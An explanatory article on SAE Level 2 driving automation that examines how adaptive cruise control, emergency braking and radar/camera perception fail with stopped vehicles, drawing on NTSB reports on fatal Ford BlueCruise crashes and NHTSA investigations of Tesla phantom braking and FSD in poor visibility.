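# Adaptive cruise control at SAE Level 2: how driver supervision and automatic emergency braking respond when sensing fails

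## Who does what at Level 2: the driver, the cruise control and the emergency brake

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. It reached the market in the 1990s. Many carmakers now combine it with lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both running, a car can follow a motorway for long stretches while the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. This is partial automation, or Level 2 on the SAE scale. A separate function, automatic emergency braking (AEB), briefly brakes hard when a collision appears imminent and the driver has not done enough to prevent it.

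On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at just under 75 mph (120 km/h). Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, was steering and holding the speed in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. The Ford hit it without slowing, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the collision in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

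Neither the driver nor ACC, AEB or forward collision warning (FCW) responded to the obstacle, although it was stationary and straight ahead, a simple problem by the standards of driving. The driver could have pressed the brake pedal. ACC often slows a car for slower traffic, but Ford had designed this one not to slow for stationary vehicles at such a speed. AEB was switched on and could have made an emergency stop or at least reduced the car's speed. FCW, which alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely, cannot brake but could have prompted the driver to do so.

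### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, defines the levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote the current version jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses the same terms in its publications and rules.

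J3016 divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into subtasks. Two are physical control: steering, and speeding up or slowing down. Another two concern everything outside the car, namely noticing and classifying what is on the road and then carrying out a suitable response. J3016 joins this second pair under the name object and event detection and response. (Planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users complete the list. Choosing the destination and the route does not count.)

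At Level 2 the system continuously controls both steering and speed, within the conditions for which its maker designed it. The driver supervises the system and "completes" the object and event detection and response. The system does some of the detecting and responding itself, since ACC has to detect the vehicle ahead in order to follow it, but the driver is responsible for events that the system cannot recognise or respond to.

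The driver must therefore handle whatever the system does not, and may not know how much that is. Above 65 mph, for example, the Mach-E's ACC does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but, as the NTSB points out, does not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had often seen the car slow behind moving lorries had no obvious way to learn that, above that speed, it would not slow for a parked one.

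SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, such as a dead camera, that keep a system from working as its designers intended. The term doesn't cover a brief lapse that follows from the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 system. Cruise control that drives toward a stopped car may therefore be working as designed and have no fault to report.

A Level 2 driver cannot wait for a signal before stepping in. In J3016, supervising means monitoring what the system is doing, responding when it does something inappropriate, and performing whatever else the driving requires. The standard gives the example of a driver who notices that ACC is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. At Level 3, the system does all of the detecting and responding while it runs, and the person in the driver's seat need only be ready to take over on request. J3016 compares that readiness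 to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without having watched the alarm. A Level 2 driver must look often enough to drive competently, though not at every instant, since ordinary drivers also glance at signs and adjust the heating.

An SAE level defines the roles of the driver and the system, regardless of how well either performs. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and a driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver. "Level 2" therefore specifies who is supposed to catch a missed obstacle, but not how often anyone does.

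### Level 1, Level 2 and "Level 2+"

On its own, ACC is a Level 1 system, although people often describe it as Level 2. Level 1 covers systems that control either speed or steering, but not both at once. Older cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to anything outside the car. ACC becomes part of Level 2 when lane centering runs alongside it, whether or not the carmaker sells the two as one product. In slides presented in 2017, SAE International applies the level to all the functions that a driver can engage together, whichever system provides each one. A car may therefore move between Levels 0, 1 and 2 during a single journey as the driver turns functions on and off.

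The ACC in a Level 2 system does the same job as in a Level 1 car and can misjudge the road in the same ways, but the driver's work changes. A Level 1 driver still steers, which is hard to do without looking at the road. At Level 2 the car also steers, so the consequences of looking away are less immediate.

Hands-free driving does not raise a system's level. BlueCruise has hands-on and hands-free modes, and both are Level 2. "Level 2+" is an industry label for the more capable hands-free systems, but J3016 has no fractional levels, so these systems are still Level 2 and require the same driver supervision. Some of the confusion comes from the standard's readership. Kim (2026) observes that J3016 was written for technical experts, but journalists and the public now use the levels too, and its language is not adapted for them.

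S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes German premium brands easing off Level 3 while introducing more advanced Level 2 systems. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which S&P Global places with the manufacturer at Level 3 and with the driver at Level 2. If carmakers continue this shift, more of the automation on the road will depend on human supervision.

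### Why the emergency brake has no level

J3016 classifies only systems that drive on a sustained basis, meaning that they keep working both when something happens on the road and when nothing does. AEB doesn't qualify because it intervenes for only a second or two, perhaps after thousands of miles in the background, and the driver's role doesn't change while it brakes. FCW only warns the driver and doesn't control the car at all. SAE International therefore leaves both outside the taxonomy, and a car with excellent emergency braking but no sustained driving automation is Level 0.

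Because AEB is not part of the definition of Level 2, a car can run at Level 2 with AEB on, off or not fitted. Ford fitted both AEB and FCW to the 2022 Mach-E, although US safety standards required neither when it built the car. Drivers cannot turn FCW off, but they can disable AEB after starting the car, and it stays off until they next switch the ignition on. BlueCruise remains available while AEB is off. After the fatal crash in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia a week later, the NTSB recommended that Ford make BlueCruise in new vehicles run only with AEB engaged.

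From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, so it must also brake in emergencies. Crash avoidance is therefore part of the automation, whereas at lower levels it is an add-on.

### Radar, cameras and sensor fusion

All of these functions depend on sensors that measure the road ahead, usually radar and a camera. Radar measures the distance to an object by timing the echo of its radio waves, and the closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works in the dark but is poor at identifying objects, and bridges and overhead signs also return echoes. Software uses images from a camera behind the windscreen to recognise cars, cyclists and lane markings. With a single lens, it has to infer distance from cues such as an object's size in the image and how fast it grows. Sensor fusion combines the radar and camera data into one estimate of what objects are present,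 where they are and how they are moving. Designers then decide how certain the system must be before the car acts on that estimate. In the Mach-E, radar alone can trigger FCW for a moving object, but AEB requires high confidence from radar and camera together, because braking in error is more dangerous than sounding a false warning.

### How much time there is

Two formulas recur in discussions of whether anyone could have braked in time. Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed:

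TTC = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. When the vehicle ahead is stopped, the closing speed is the car's own speed, so a stationary obstacle leaves much less time than a slow lorry at the same distance.

Stopping distance has two parts, the distance that the car covers before the brakes come on and the distance that it covers while braking:

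stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. The first part grows in proportion to speed, while the second, the braking distance, grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres per second. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which drivers took on average 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance away from the road, and 2 seconds after a longer one. If the driver responds in 1.5 seconds and the car slows at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road, it travels 50 metres before braking begins and another 80 metres before it stops. The total of 130 metres corresponds to a TTC of about 3.9 seconds. The Honda was visible for about 12 seconds, so on these figures an attentive driver could have taken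 about 8 seconds to notice that it was not moving and still stopped short of it. A driver can also steer, and the one ahead of the Mach-E avoided the Honda by changing lanes.

AEB does not need the 1.5 seconds. If its brakes reach full force at once, which is a slightly optimistic assumption, it needs only the 80 metres, or a TTC of 2.4 seconds. It also helps when it starts too late to prevent a collision. Braking over the last 40 metres would have cut the speed at impact from 75 mph to about 53 mph, making the collision less violent but still severe.

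### The safety argument

J3016 imposes no requirements and makes no claim that its division of labour is safe. The case for relying on Level 2 when the sensing fails has to come from somewhere else. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The driver notices the failure in time to act.
2. The car can detect when the driver is not watching.
3. If the driver does not act, AEB does.
4. These safeguards do not fail for the same reason as the cruise control.

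Safety at Level 2 depends mostly on the driver. Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to safe Level 2 automation is the human supervisor's ability to intervene effectively when necessary, which he calls easier said than done. The time available limits what the driver can do. At motorway speed, on the figures above, a driver who first recognises a stopped car 3 seconds before impact can swerve or reduce the force of the collision, but can no longer stop in time.

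Detecting inattention matters because it helps keep the driver supervising. A driver monitoring system uses sensors, often a camera aimed at the face, to assess whether the driver is attending to the road, and it issues alerts when the driver appears inattentive. SAE International describes such monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse, including overreliance, which is the habit of using automation without properly checking it or in places it was not designed for. According to J3016, monitoring is useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, but Level 2 requires neither monitoring nor AEB. Whether the second and third premises hold therefore depends on the model and, where the driver can turn AEB off, on whether it is on.

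The last premise concerns how the safeguards relate to one another, and it is easy to assume without noticing. A collision of the San Antonio kind requires ACC to miss the obstacle, the driver to miss it as well, and AEB to do nothing. Its probability is

P(ACC misses) × P(driver misses, given that ACC has) × P(AEB misses, given that both have)

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a weaker backup for adaptive cruise control (ACC) when both tend to miss the same vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACC misses one stopped vehicle in 100, drivers fail to catch one in 100 of those, and AEB misses one stopped vehicle in 10. If the failures are unrelated, one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision without braking. But if AEB uses the same radar and camera as ACC, it might miss nine in ten of the vehicles that ACC misses. The figure would then be about one in 11,000, even though AEB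 still misses only one stopped vehicle in 10 overall. J3016 treats the driving automation and the car's other systems as separate actors, but SAE International acknowledges that in practice they may share hardware and software.

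## What counts as a perception failure

ACC can drive toward a stopped car because the sensors missed the car, because they detected it but measured it wrongly, or because the software did not act on a correct measurement. The chance that the emergency brake will also fail depends on which of these happened.

A perception failure is a wrong or missing account of what is on the road ahead. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, use three classes. The system may get an object's position or speed wrong. It may be wrong about whether an object exists, either by missing a real one or by registering one that is not there. Or it may mislabel an object, for example as a pedestrian instead of a vehicle. They avoid calling all of these "errors" because a car beyond the radar's range goes undetected even when nothing has malfunctioned.

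Errors can occur at any of the several processing steps between a radar echo and a decision to brake. Radar first produces single points, each with a distance, an angle and a relative speed. Software groups the points that seem to belong to one object, then tracks each group by predicting its next position and matching the prediction to new points. This produces a list of objects. ACC then selects the vehicle ahead in its own lane and keeps its distance from it.

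### How an object goes missing, or appears from nowhere

The system can miss an object entirely or detect it too late. According to Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, a page from an owner's manual, motorcycles and vehicles away from the centre of the lane can remain undetected. Volvo adds that the radar may be slow to pick up a vehicle that pulls into the gap ahead, because the radar's field of view is limited. At motorway speed, a late detection can be of little use. In the Philadelphia crash, the Mach-E first registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact.

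The system may also detect a vehicle but misjudge its distance. Radio waves can bounce off the road surface and return from the underbody of the vehicle ahead instead of its rear. The measured point is then further forward, so the gap appears longer than it is. With a single camera, the software will also overestimate the distance if it mistakes a small vehicle for one of normal size.

On bends, ACC can also assign a vehicle to the wrong lane. The vehicle straight ahead of the radar may be in the next lane, while the one ACC should follow is at the edge of the radar's view or outside it. Scholtes and Eckstein note that the system may then take the wrong vehicle for the one in front.

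Detecting an object is not always enough to trigger a response. The software also estimates how likely the object is to be real and in the way, and it acts only above some threshold. When the Mach-E in Philadelphia finally detected the stopped car, its confidence that the car was a threat was too low for it to request emergency braking. The NTSB thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar had detected the car and the camera had not. The detection was both late and weak, and many real cases will similarly fall under more than one heading.

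Finally, the system can detect a hazard that isn't there or mistake something harmless for one. Drivers call it phantom braking when the car brakes in response. Scholtes and Eckstein cite a driving campaign by comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, that looked for incorrect emergency braking. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten braking events in which the human driver did not intervene. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that bridges and gantries can trigger incorrect braking outside the test track.

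### Why stopped vehicles are hard for radar

Radar measures relative speed directly and accurately. If a car travelling at 33 metres per second (about 75 mph) is behind a lorry travelling at 25, the lorry's echo has a closing speed of 8 metres per second. Nothing fixed to the ground has that closing speed, so the software can classify the echo as a moving vehicle with fair confidence.

A car travelling at 33 metres per second closes on a stopped car ahead at that speed, and at nearly the same speed on every other stationary object ahead, such as sign gantries, crash barriers, bridges and trees. Closing speed is the quantity radar measures best, but it does not help distinguish a stopped car from a road sign.

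The software has to separate them by position instead, which radar measures less well. Many car radars cover only a narrow vertical angle, which makes it difficult to tell whether an object is on the road or above it. Distance makes this worse. Braking at half the force assumed earlier for an emergency stop, a car at this speed needs about 160 metres to stop. At that distance, the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is less than 2 degrees above the road surface, and a lane 3.6 metres wide spans only about 1.3 degrees. A small error in angle makes the bridge appear to be on the road, or a sign on the verge appear to be in the lane. The angles widen as the car gets closer, but by then it has less room to brake.

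According to *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018), a key strategy for dealing with this in early ACC systems was to ignore anything that wasn't moving, because radar measured objects' speed well but their position only crudely. The designers were building a feature for motorways, where most stationary objects near the car's path are not in it.

How ACC responds to a stationary vehicle often depends on whether its sensors have ever registered that vehicle moving. If a lorry brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it, the software has already classified it as a vehicle and can continue to treat it as one. A car that broke down ten minutes earlier was never tracked in motion. ACC may therefore stop smoothly behind one stationary vehicle but keep driving towards another that looks much the same to the driver.

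Cameras can help identify what the radar has found, which has eased the problem but not removed it. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may still delay or withhold emergency braking when radar alone indicates a stationary vehicle. Koopman, quoted in Carrier Management, explains that the radars typically used for automatic braking cannot distinguish very well between a road sign and a stopped vehicle, and that a car that braked for every object would produce endless false alarms. Suzuki warns owners in one manual that its radar may not detect stopped vehicles and may also mistake footbridges, overpasses and road signs for vehicles.

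A vehicle stopped half on the shoulder is harder still, because only part of it is in the lane and it is close to the barriers and posts that the software is supposed to ignore. *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets* (2024) describes this as a challenge for both warnings and emergency braking, because it is difficult to identify the threat consistently without also reacting to harmless roadside structures.

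### Where cameras fail

A camera system has to recognise objects, usually with a neural network trained on labelled pictures. For each object it finds, the network gives a location, a label and a confidence score. It needs enough contrast to separate the object from the background, and the object needs to resemble something in the training pictures.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. They used a standard accuracy score that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Scores fell most at night, by up to 62.9%. The least robust detector kept about 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

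These were research models, and a carmaker can include night and bad weather in its training, so the figures are not miss rates for cars on sale. The night and bad-weather images also came from a different collection, so different streets and cameras may account for some of the loss. The experiment still shows that good results on a clear day are poor evidence of how the same detector will perform at night.

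In the dark, little more than a vehicle's lights may be visible to a camera. Ford's Mach-E manual warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. A low sun shining into the lens can also wash out part of the image and hide whatever is there, and adjusting the exposure only partly helps.

Fog lowers contrast across the whole scene. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines the effect on cameras that detect drones, which is a different task, but the mechanism should carry over. As the simulated fog thickened, the detector's confidence scores fell until drones dropped below the threshold and disappeared from the output. The remaining detections were still accurately placed. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. If car cameras behave similarly, the display will omit some vehicles while still showing others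 in the right place, so a driver cannot count on it looking unreliable before vehicles go missing.

Unfamiliar shapes are a problem even in good light. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, performance on buses fell most when conditions changed. This may be partly because the training images contained about 2,700 buses and nearly 140,000 cars, but the night images included only 57 buses, too few for a firm figure. Motorcycles are common enough on real roads, but they are small. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated seven of 30 vehicles "poor" in one set of emergency-braking tests. According to AMCN's *US, Europe tests show too many cars with driver-assist don’t recognise motorcycles*, all seven hit a stationary dummy motorcyclist even at the lowest test speed, 50 km/h (31 mph).

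Darkness and glare have little effect on radar, which is a good reason to fit both radar and a camera. How much this helps depends on how the designers combine them. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car will miss fewer hazards but react to the false detections of both. If both must detect a hazard, as for emergency braking in the Mach-E, false alarms become rarer, but a camera that cannot make out a dark car at night can prevent braking even when the radar has detected that car correctly.

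### Ford's 65 mph rule

When the Mach-E's ACC does not slow for a stationary vehicle because of the 65 mph rule, perception may not have failed. The sensors may have detected the stopped car at the right distance and in the right lane, and the software disregarded it because Ford designed it to. On a strict reading, this is a design limit rather than a perception failure.

However, Ford adopted the limit because of what its sensors cannot do. Its representatives told the NTSB that the probability of selecting the wrong target rises at long range, and at high speed the system has to respond at long range. Ford was also concerned about how sudden, unnecessary braking would affect surrounding traffic. It believes the weight it gives to false detections is consistent with the rest of the industry. This reason for the limit would disappear if radar and camera could reliably tell a parked car from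 a bridge abutment at 160 metres.

So the rule is a design limit that compensates for a weakness in perception, and raising the 65 mph threshold would not fix that weakness. Below that speed, ACC may respond to stationary vehicles, but only if the sensors identify them as hazards, which any of the failures described above can prevent.

The distinction matters most for what a manufacturer can tell its customers. Nobody can list in advance which cars a detector will miss on a dark night, but Ford knew its own 65 mph limit and could have printed it. The owner's manual omits the limit and describes FCW and AEB as able to detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, with a general caution that performance may degrade in some conditions. A careful reader could have concluded that the systems would respond to stopped cars on a motorway.

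Volvo Cars, by contrast, states in its manual that ACC does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles, and tells the driver to intervene when the system fails to detect a vehicle in front. This limit is more restrictive than Ford's. Warnings in a manual may not reach many people, though. A study for the Utah Department of Transportation notes that many drivers do not know that ACC may not respond as expected to stationary objects.

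### What fewer misses cost

A example with invented numbers makes Ford's concern about false alarms easier to assess. Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 100,000 stationary objects that might be in the way. Ten are stopped vehicles, and the other 99,990 are signs, bridges, barriers and so on. The designers can set a high threshold, so that the car brakes only when the software is very confident, or a low one, so that it also brakes when the software is less confident.

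| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stopped vehicles missed | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless objects that trigger braking | 1 in 10,000, or about 10 | 1 in 1,000, or about 100 |
| Share of braking that is for a real vehicle | 7 of 17, or 41% | 9 of 109, or 8% |

With the low threshold, the car still classifies 99.9% of harmless objects correctly, but more than nine in ten of its brakings are unnecessary. This happens because stopped vehicles have a low base rate. They are so rare among stationary objects that even a 0.1% error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alarms than there are real hazards.

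Lowering the threshold saves two misses and adds 90 false brakings. If *M* is the average harm from a miss and *F* the average harm from a false braking, the low threshold is better when

2*M* > 90*F*

or when a miss does more than 45 times as much harm. A collision with a stopped car at 75 mph surely does more than 45 times as much harm as a brief slowdown on an empty road, so it might seem that designers should always choose the low threshold.

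But a miss leads to a collision only if the driver also fails to act. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 misses, the average harm from a miss is a hundredth of the harm from a collision, and a collision must be more than 4,500 times as bad as a false braking to justify the low threshold. A designer who trusts the driver therefore has a reason to raise the threshold and accept more misses. If drivers are less attentive than the designer assumed, that threshold will be too high.

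Better sensors can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. For example, a detector that found nine of the ten stopped vehicles and braked for only one harmless object in 10,000 would improve on both columns of the table.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated both kinds of mistake in Tesla cars. In February 2022, it opened an investigation into unexpected braking, covering about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It announced the closure on 2 July 2026, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

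The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), concerns braking by ACC and the Level 2 systems built on it, and treats AEB as separate. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of those ranges, is about half the deceleration of an emergency stop. Many complaints described sunny days with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

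After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, or roughly one for every 27 cars. It identified no collisions. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

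Tesla began dropping radar from its driver-assistance systems in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with this change. But phantom braking predated it. Scholtes and Eckstein, writing as the change began, cite a survey in which Tesla owners already reported phantom braking, partly at overhead structures, a known weakness of radar. Shadows are more likely to cause problems for a camera. The complaints cannot prove that shadows caused the braking, but they fit the idea that removing a sensor removes its characteristic false alarms and leaves the car more exposed to those of the remaining sensor.

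### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The other investigation concerns hazards that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, missed. FSD is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also steers on city streets. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, when the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. After this stage, NHTSA either seeks a recall or closes the case (Electrek, 2026). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

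When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. The alleged defect involves this software as well as the cameras' poor performance in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA is asking whether the software works. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it has reviewed the system did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this type, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

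The system can also fail to estimate correctly how well its own sensors are working, which the list of missing and misplaced objects does not cover. For a supervising driver, that may be worse than a single missed car, because a warning of poor visibility would tell the driver to take over before any particular hazard appeared. Without that warning, a driver in fog may be unable to tell whether an empty display means an empty road. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that it was up to them to intervene.

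Tesla has since updated the software. It began work on the update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says that a newer way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It went further in a public post quoted in the letter, claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA still has concerns, based on the available data, about both the original and updated versions of the warning software, and it is looking at six more recent incidents.

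Comparing 25,900 reports of phantom braking with nine crashes does not show that false alarms are the bigger problem. Drivers feel every false braking and can complain about it, whereas a missed vehicle may leave no record if the driver brakes in time. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused the visibility crashes to be under-reported.

The agency asked Tesla about the trade-off in a letter of 2 July, the day it announced the end of the phantom-braking case. It requested details of every FSD update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on the rate of missed detections. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requested the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The original deadline was 12 August. NHTSA's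 *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about false braking and the radar document. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in California on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

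## What adaptive cruise control does when its picture of the road is wrong

When ACC fails to detect a car or measures its distance wrongly, the danger comes from how it then uses the accelerator and brakes. Depending on the error, the car may speed up, brake late or hold the speed the driver set.

### From a measured gap to an acceleration

ACC repeats a short calculation many times a second. It selects the vehicle ahead in its own lane, measures the gap and the difference in speed, works out how long the gap should be, and commands an acceleration that brings the real gap closer to the desired one. Engineers usually define the desired gap by a time headway, the number of seconds the car needs to cover it, so the gap lengthens with speed. A simple version is the constant-time-gap law:

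desired gap = *d*₀ + *h* × *v*

*a* = *k*₁ × (*d* − desired gap) + *k*₂ × (*u* − *v*)

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead and *d* the measured gap. The designers choose *d*₀, the gap to leave at a standstill, and the driver can usually adjust the headway *h*. The commanded acceleration is *a*, and a negative value means braking. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed.

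Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) is 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 25 metres per second. With a standstill gap of 5 metres and a headway of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 50 metres. The car has 10 metres to spare but is closing at 5 metres per second. If *k*₁ is 0.2 and *k*₂ is 0.8, which are invented but plausible values, the command is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2 metres per second squared, so the car brakes moderately before the gap becomes too short.

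If ACC has no vehicle to follow, it does not use this law and brings the car to the set speed, as older cruise control does. Many designs are more elaborate. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on model predictive control, which chooses an acceleration by forecasting how the gap will change. This method still depends on the measured distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, so the same errors affect it too.

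### How hard ACC may brake

Designers also limit how hard the software can make the car accelerate or brake. In openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software for more than 300 car models, a device between the software and the car blocks any command outside the range from −3.5 to +2 metres per second squared. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes these limits as a conservative design based on ISO 22179, an international standard for ACC.

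Other systems may brake harder. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, credits ACC with braking of up to 5 metres per second squared, plus a 10% tolerance, under the test rules in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026). It does not count harder braking as ACC performance.

Gentle braking is more comfortable and gives the traffic behind more time to react. It also limits the effect of a false detection. Two seconds at openpilot's limit take about 16 mph off the car's speed, which is unpleasant but much less than an emergency stop would. The price is distance. From 75 mph (33.5 metres per second), with the brakes at full strength from the start, the figures are:

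| Deceleration | Distance to stop | Time to collision when braking must start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² (openpilot's limit) | 160 m | 4.8 s |
| 5 m/s² (Euro NCAP's limit for ACC) | 112 m | 3.4 s |
| 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road) | 80 m | 2.4 s |
| 9.8 m/s² (1 g, near the limit of a car's grip) | 57 m | 1.7 s |

ACC limited to braking at 3.5 metres per second squared must recognise a stopped car at about twice the distance needed for emergency braking, and nearly three times the distance needed for a stop at 1 g. If it first recognises the car at 80 metres and ACC alone brakes, the vehicle will still hit the car at about 53 mph.

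Slower-moving traffic is far less demanding than stopped traffic, because ACC only has to slow the car to the speed of the vehicle ahead. Behind a lorry travelling at 25 metres per second, the same car closes the gap by only about 10 metres while braking at 3.5 metres per second squared. An ACC system can therefore handle moving traffic smoothly for years and still recognise stopped cars too late.

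### When ACC loses the vehicle ahead

Suppose the car is following that lorry at a steady 25 metres per second, 42.5 metres back, with a set speed of 75 mph. If the sensors lose the lorry, or the software assigns it to the next lane on a bend, ACC accelerates towards the set speed. At openpilot's limit of 2 metres per second squared, the car would reach the lorry in about 7 seconds, or about 9 at half that acceleration.

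The car was following safely until the error created the danger. An attentive driver gets a clue, because the car speeds up towards a lorry in plain view. When ACC never detects a stopped car, the driver gets no such clue, because the car just holds its speed.

### When the distance is too long

In the first example, the car was 60 metres behind the lorry and braking at 2 metres per second squared. If the sensors measure 70 metres instead, the command becomes 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5, which is zero, so the car keeps closing on the lorry and brakes later. If the error persists, the car settles 32.5 metres behind the lorry instead of 42.5.

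The same error matters more in slow traffic, where the desired gap is shorter. When traffic stops, ACC aims for a gap of 5 metres. A car that still overestimates the distance by 10 metres would hit the vehicle ahead before it measured a 5-metre gap.

When a camera system misjudges a vehicle's size, the error in its distance estimate grows with distance. Suppose a car using the example law approaches a stopped car at 75 mph, with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared. It starts to brake at 189 metres and stops in time. If the system overestimates every distance by 20%, it starts to brake at 158 metres and hits the stopped car at about 20 mph. The driver would feel the brakes come on and might reasonably assume that ACC was handling the situation.

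Late braking does not always indicate an error. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, openpilot sometimes braked hard only when it was very close to the vehicle ahead, even when nobody had interfered with its perception. A driver used to this would find it hard to tell late braking from no braking until little distance remained.

### When the vehicle ahead moves aside

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stopped vehicle that it may have hidden from the camera, the driver and, at least partly, the radar.

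Suppose two vehicles travel at the same speed, one second apart. The leading one starts to change lanes 3 seconds before it would hit a stopped car, and the following car can see the stopped car 1.5 seconds later. The following car is then 2.5 seconds from a collision. To stop from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a*, it needs a time to collision of at least *v* ÷ (2*a*), so the highest speed from which it can stop is 2 × *a* × 2.5. That gives about 39 mph at openpilot's limit and 56 mph at 5 metres per second squared. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would be enough from 78 mph, but only if the system recognised the stopped car and braked without any delay.

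ACC may also disregard the revealed car, because the sensors have probably never registered it as moving. The system then treats the lane ahead as empty, and if it had slowed behind the departing vehicle, it accelerates towards the stopped car.

According to the NTSB, a driver ahead of the Mach-E swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before each of the two fatal crashes. In San Antonio, the Honda was visible long enough that lack of time does not explain the collision. But both Mach-Es were travelling fast enough for Ford's 65 mph rule to apply.

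### Why there is usually no warning

A car can warn the driver about a sensor fault it can detect. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) includes a test in which technicians cover a radar or camera while the car is moving. The car earns points if the assistance switches off within two minutes and a warning appears within five.

The Kia EV3 earned all 25 points for handling sensor failure in an earlier version of the assessment. Yet Euro NCAP cautions in the disclaimer to *Kia EV3 Highway Driving Assist 2* (2025) that such systems may fail to detect stationary objects. A covered radar produces an abnormal signal that software can check for. But when a working radar misses a stopped car, or the software discards the echo as a roadside object, ACC receives the same information as it would on an empty road, so it reports no fault and stays on.

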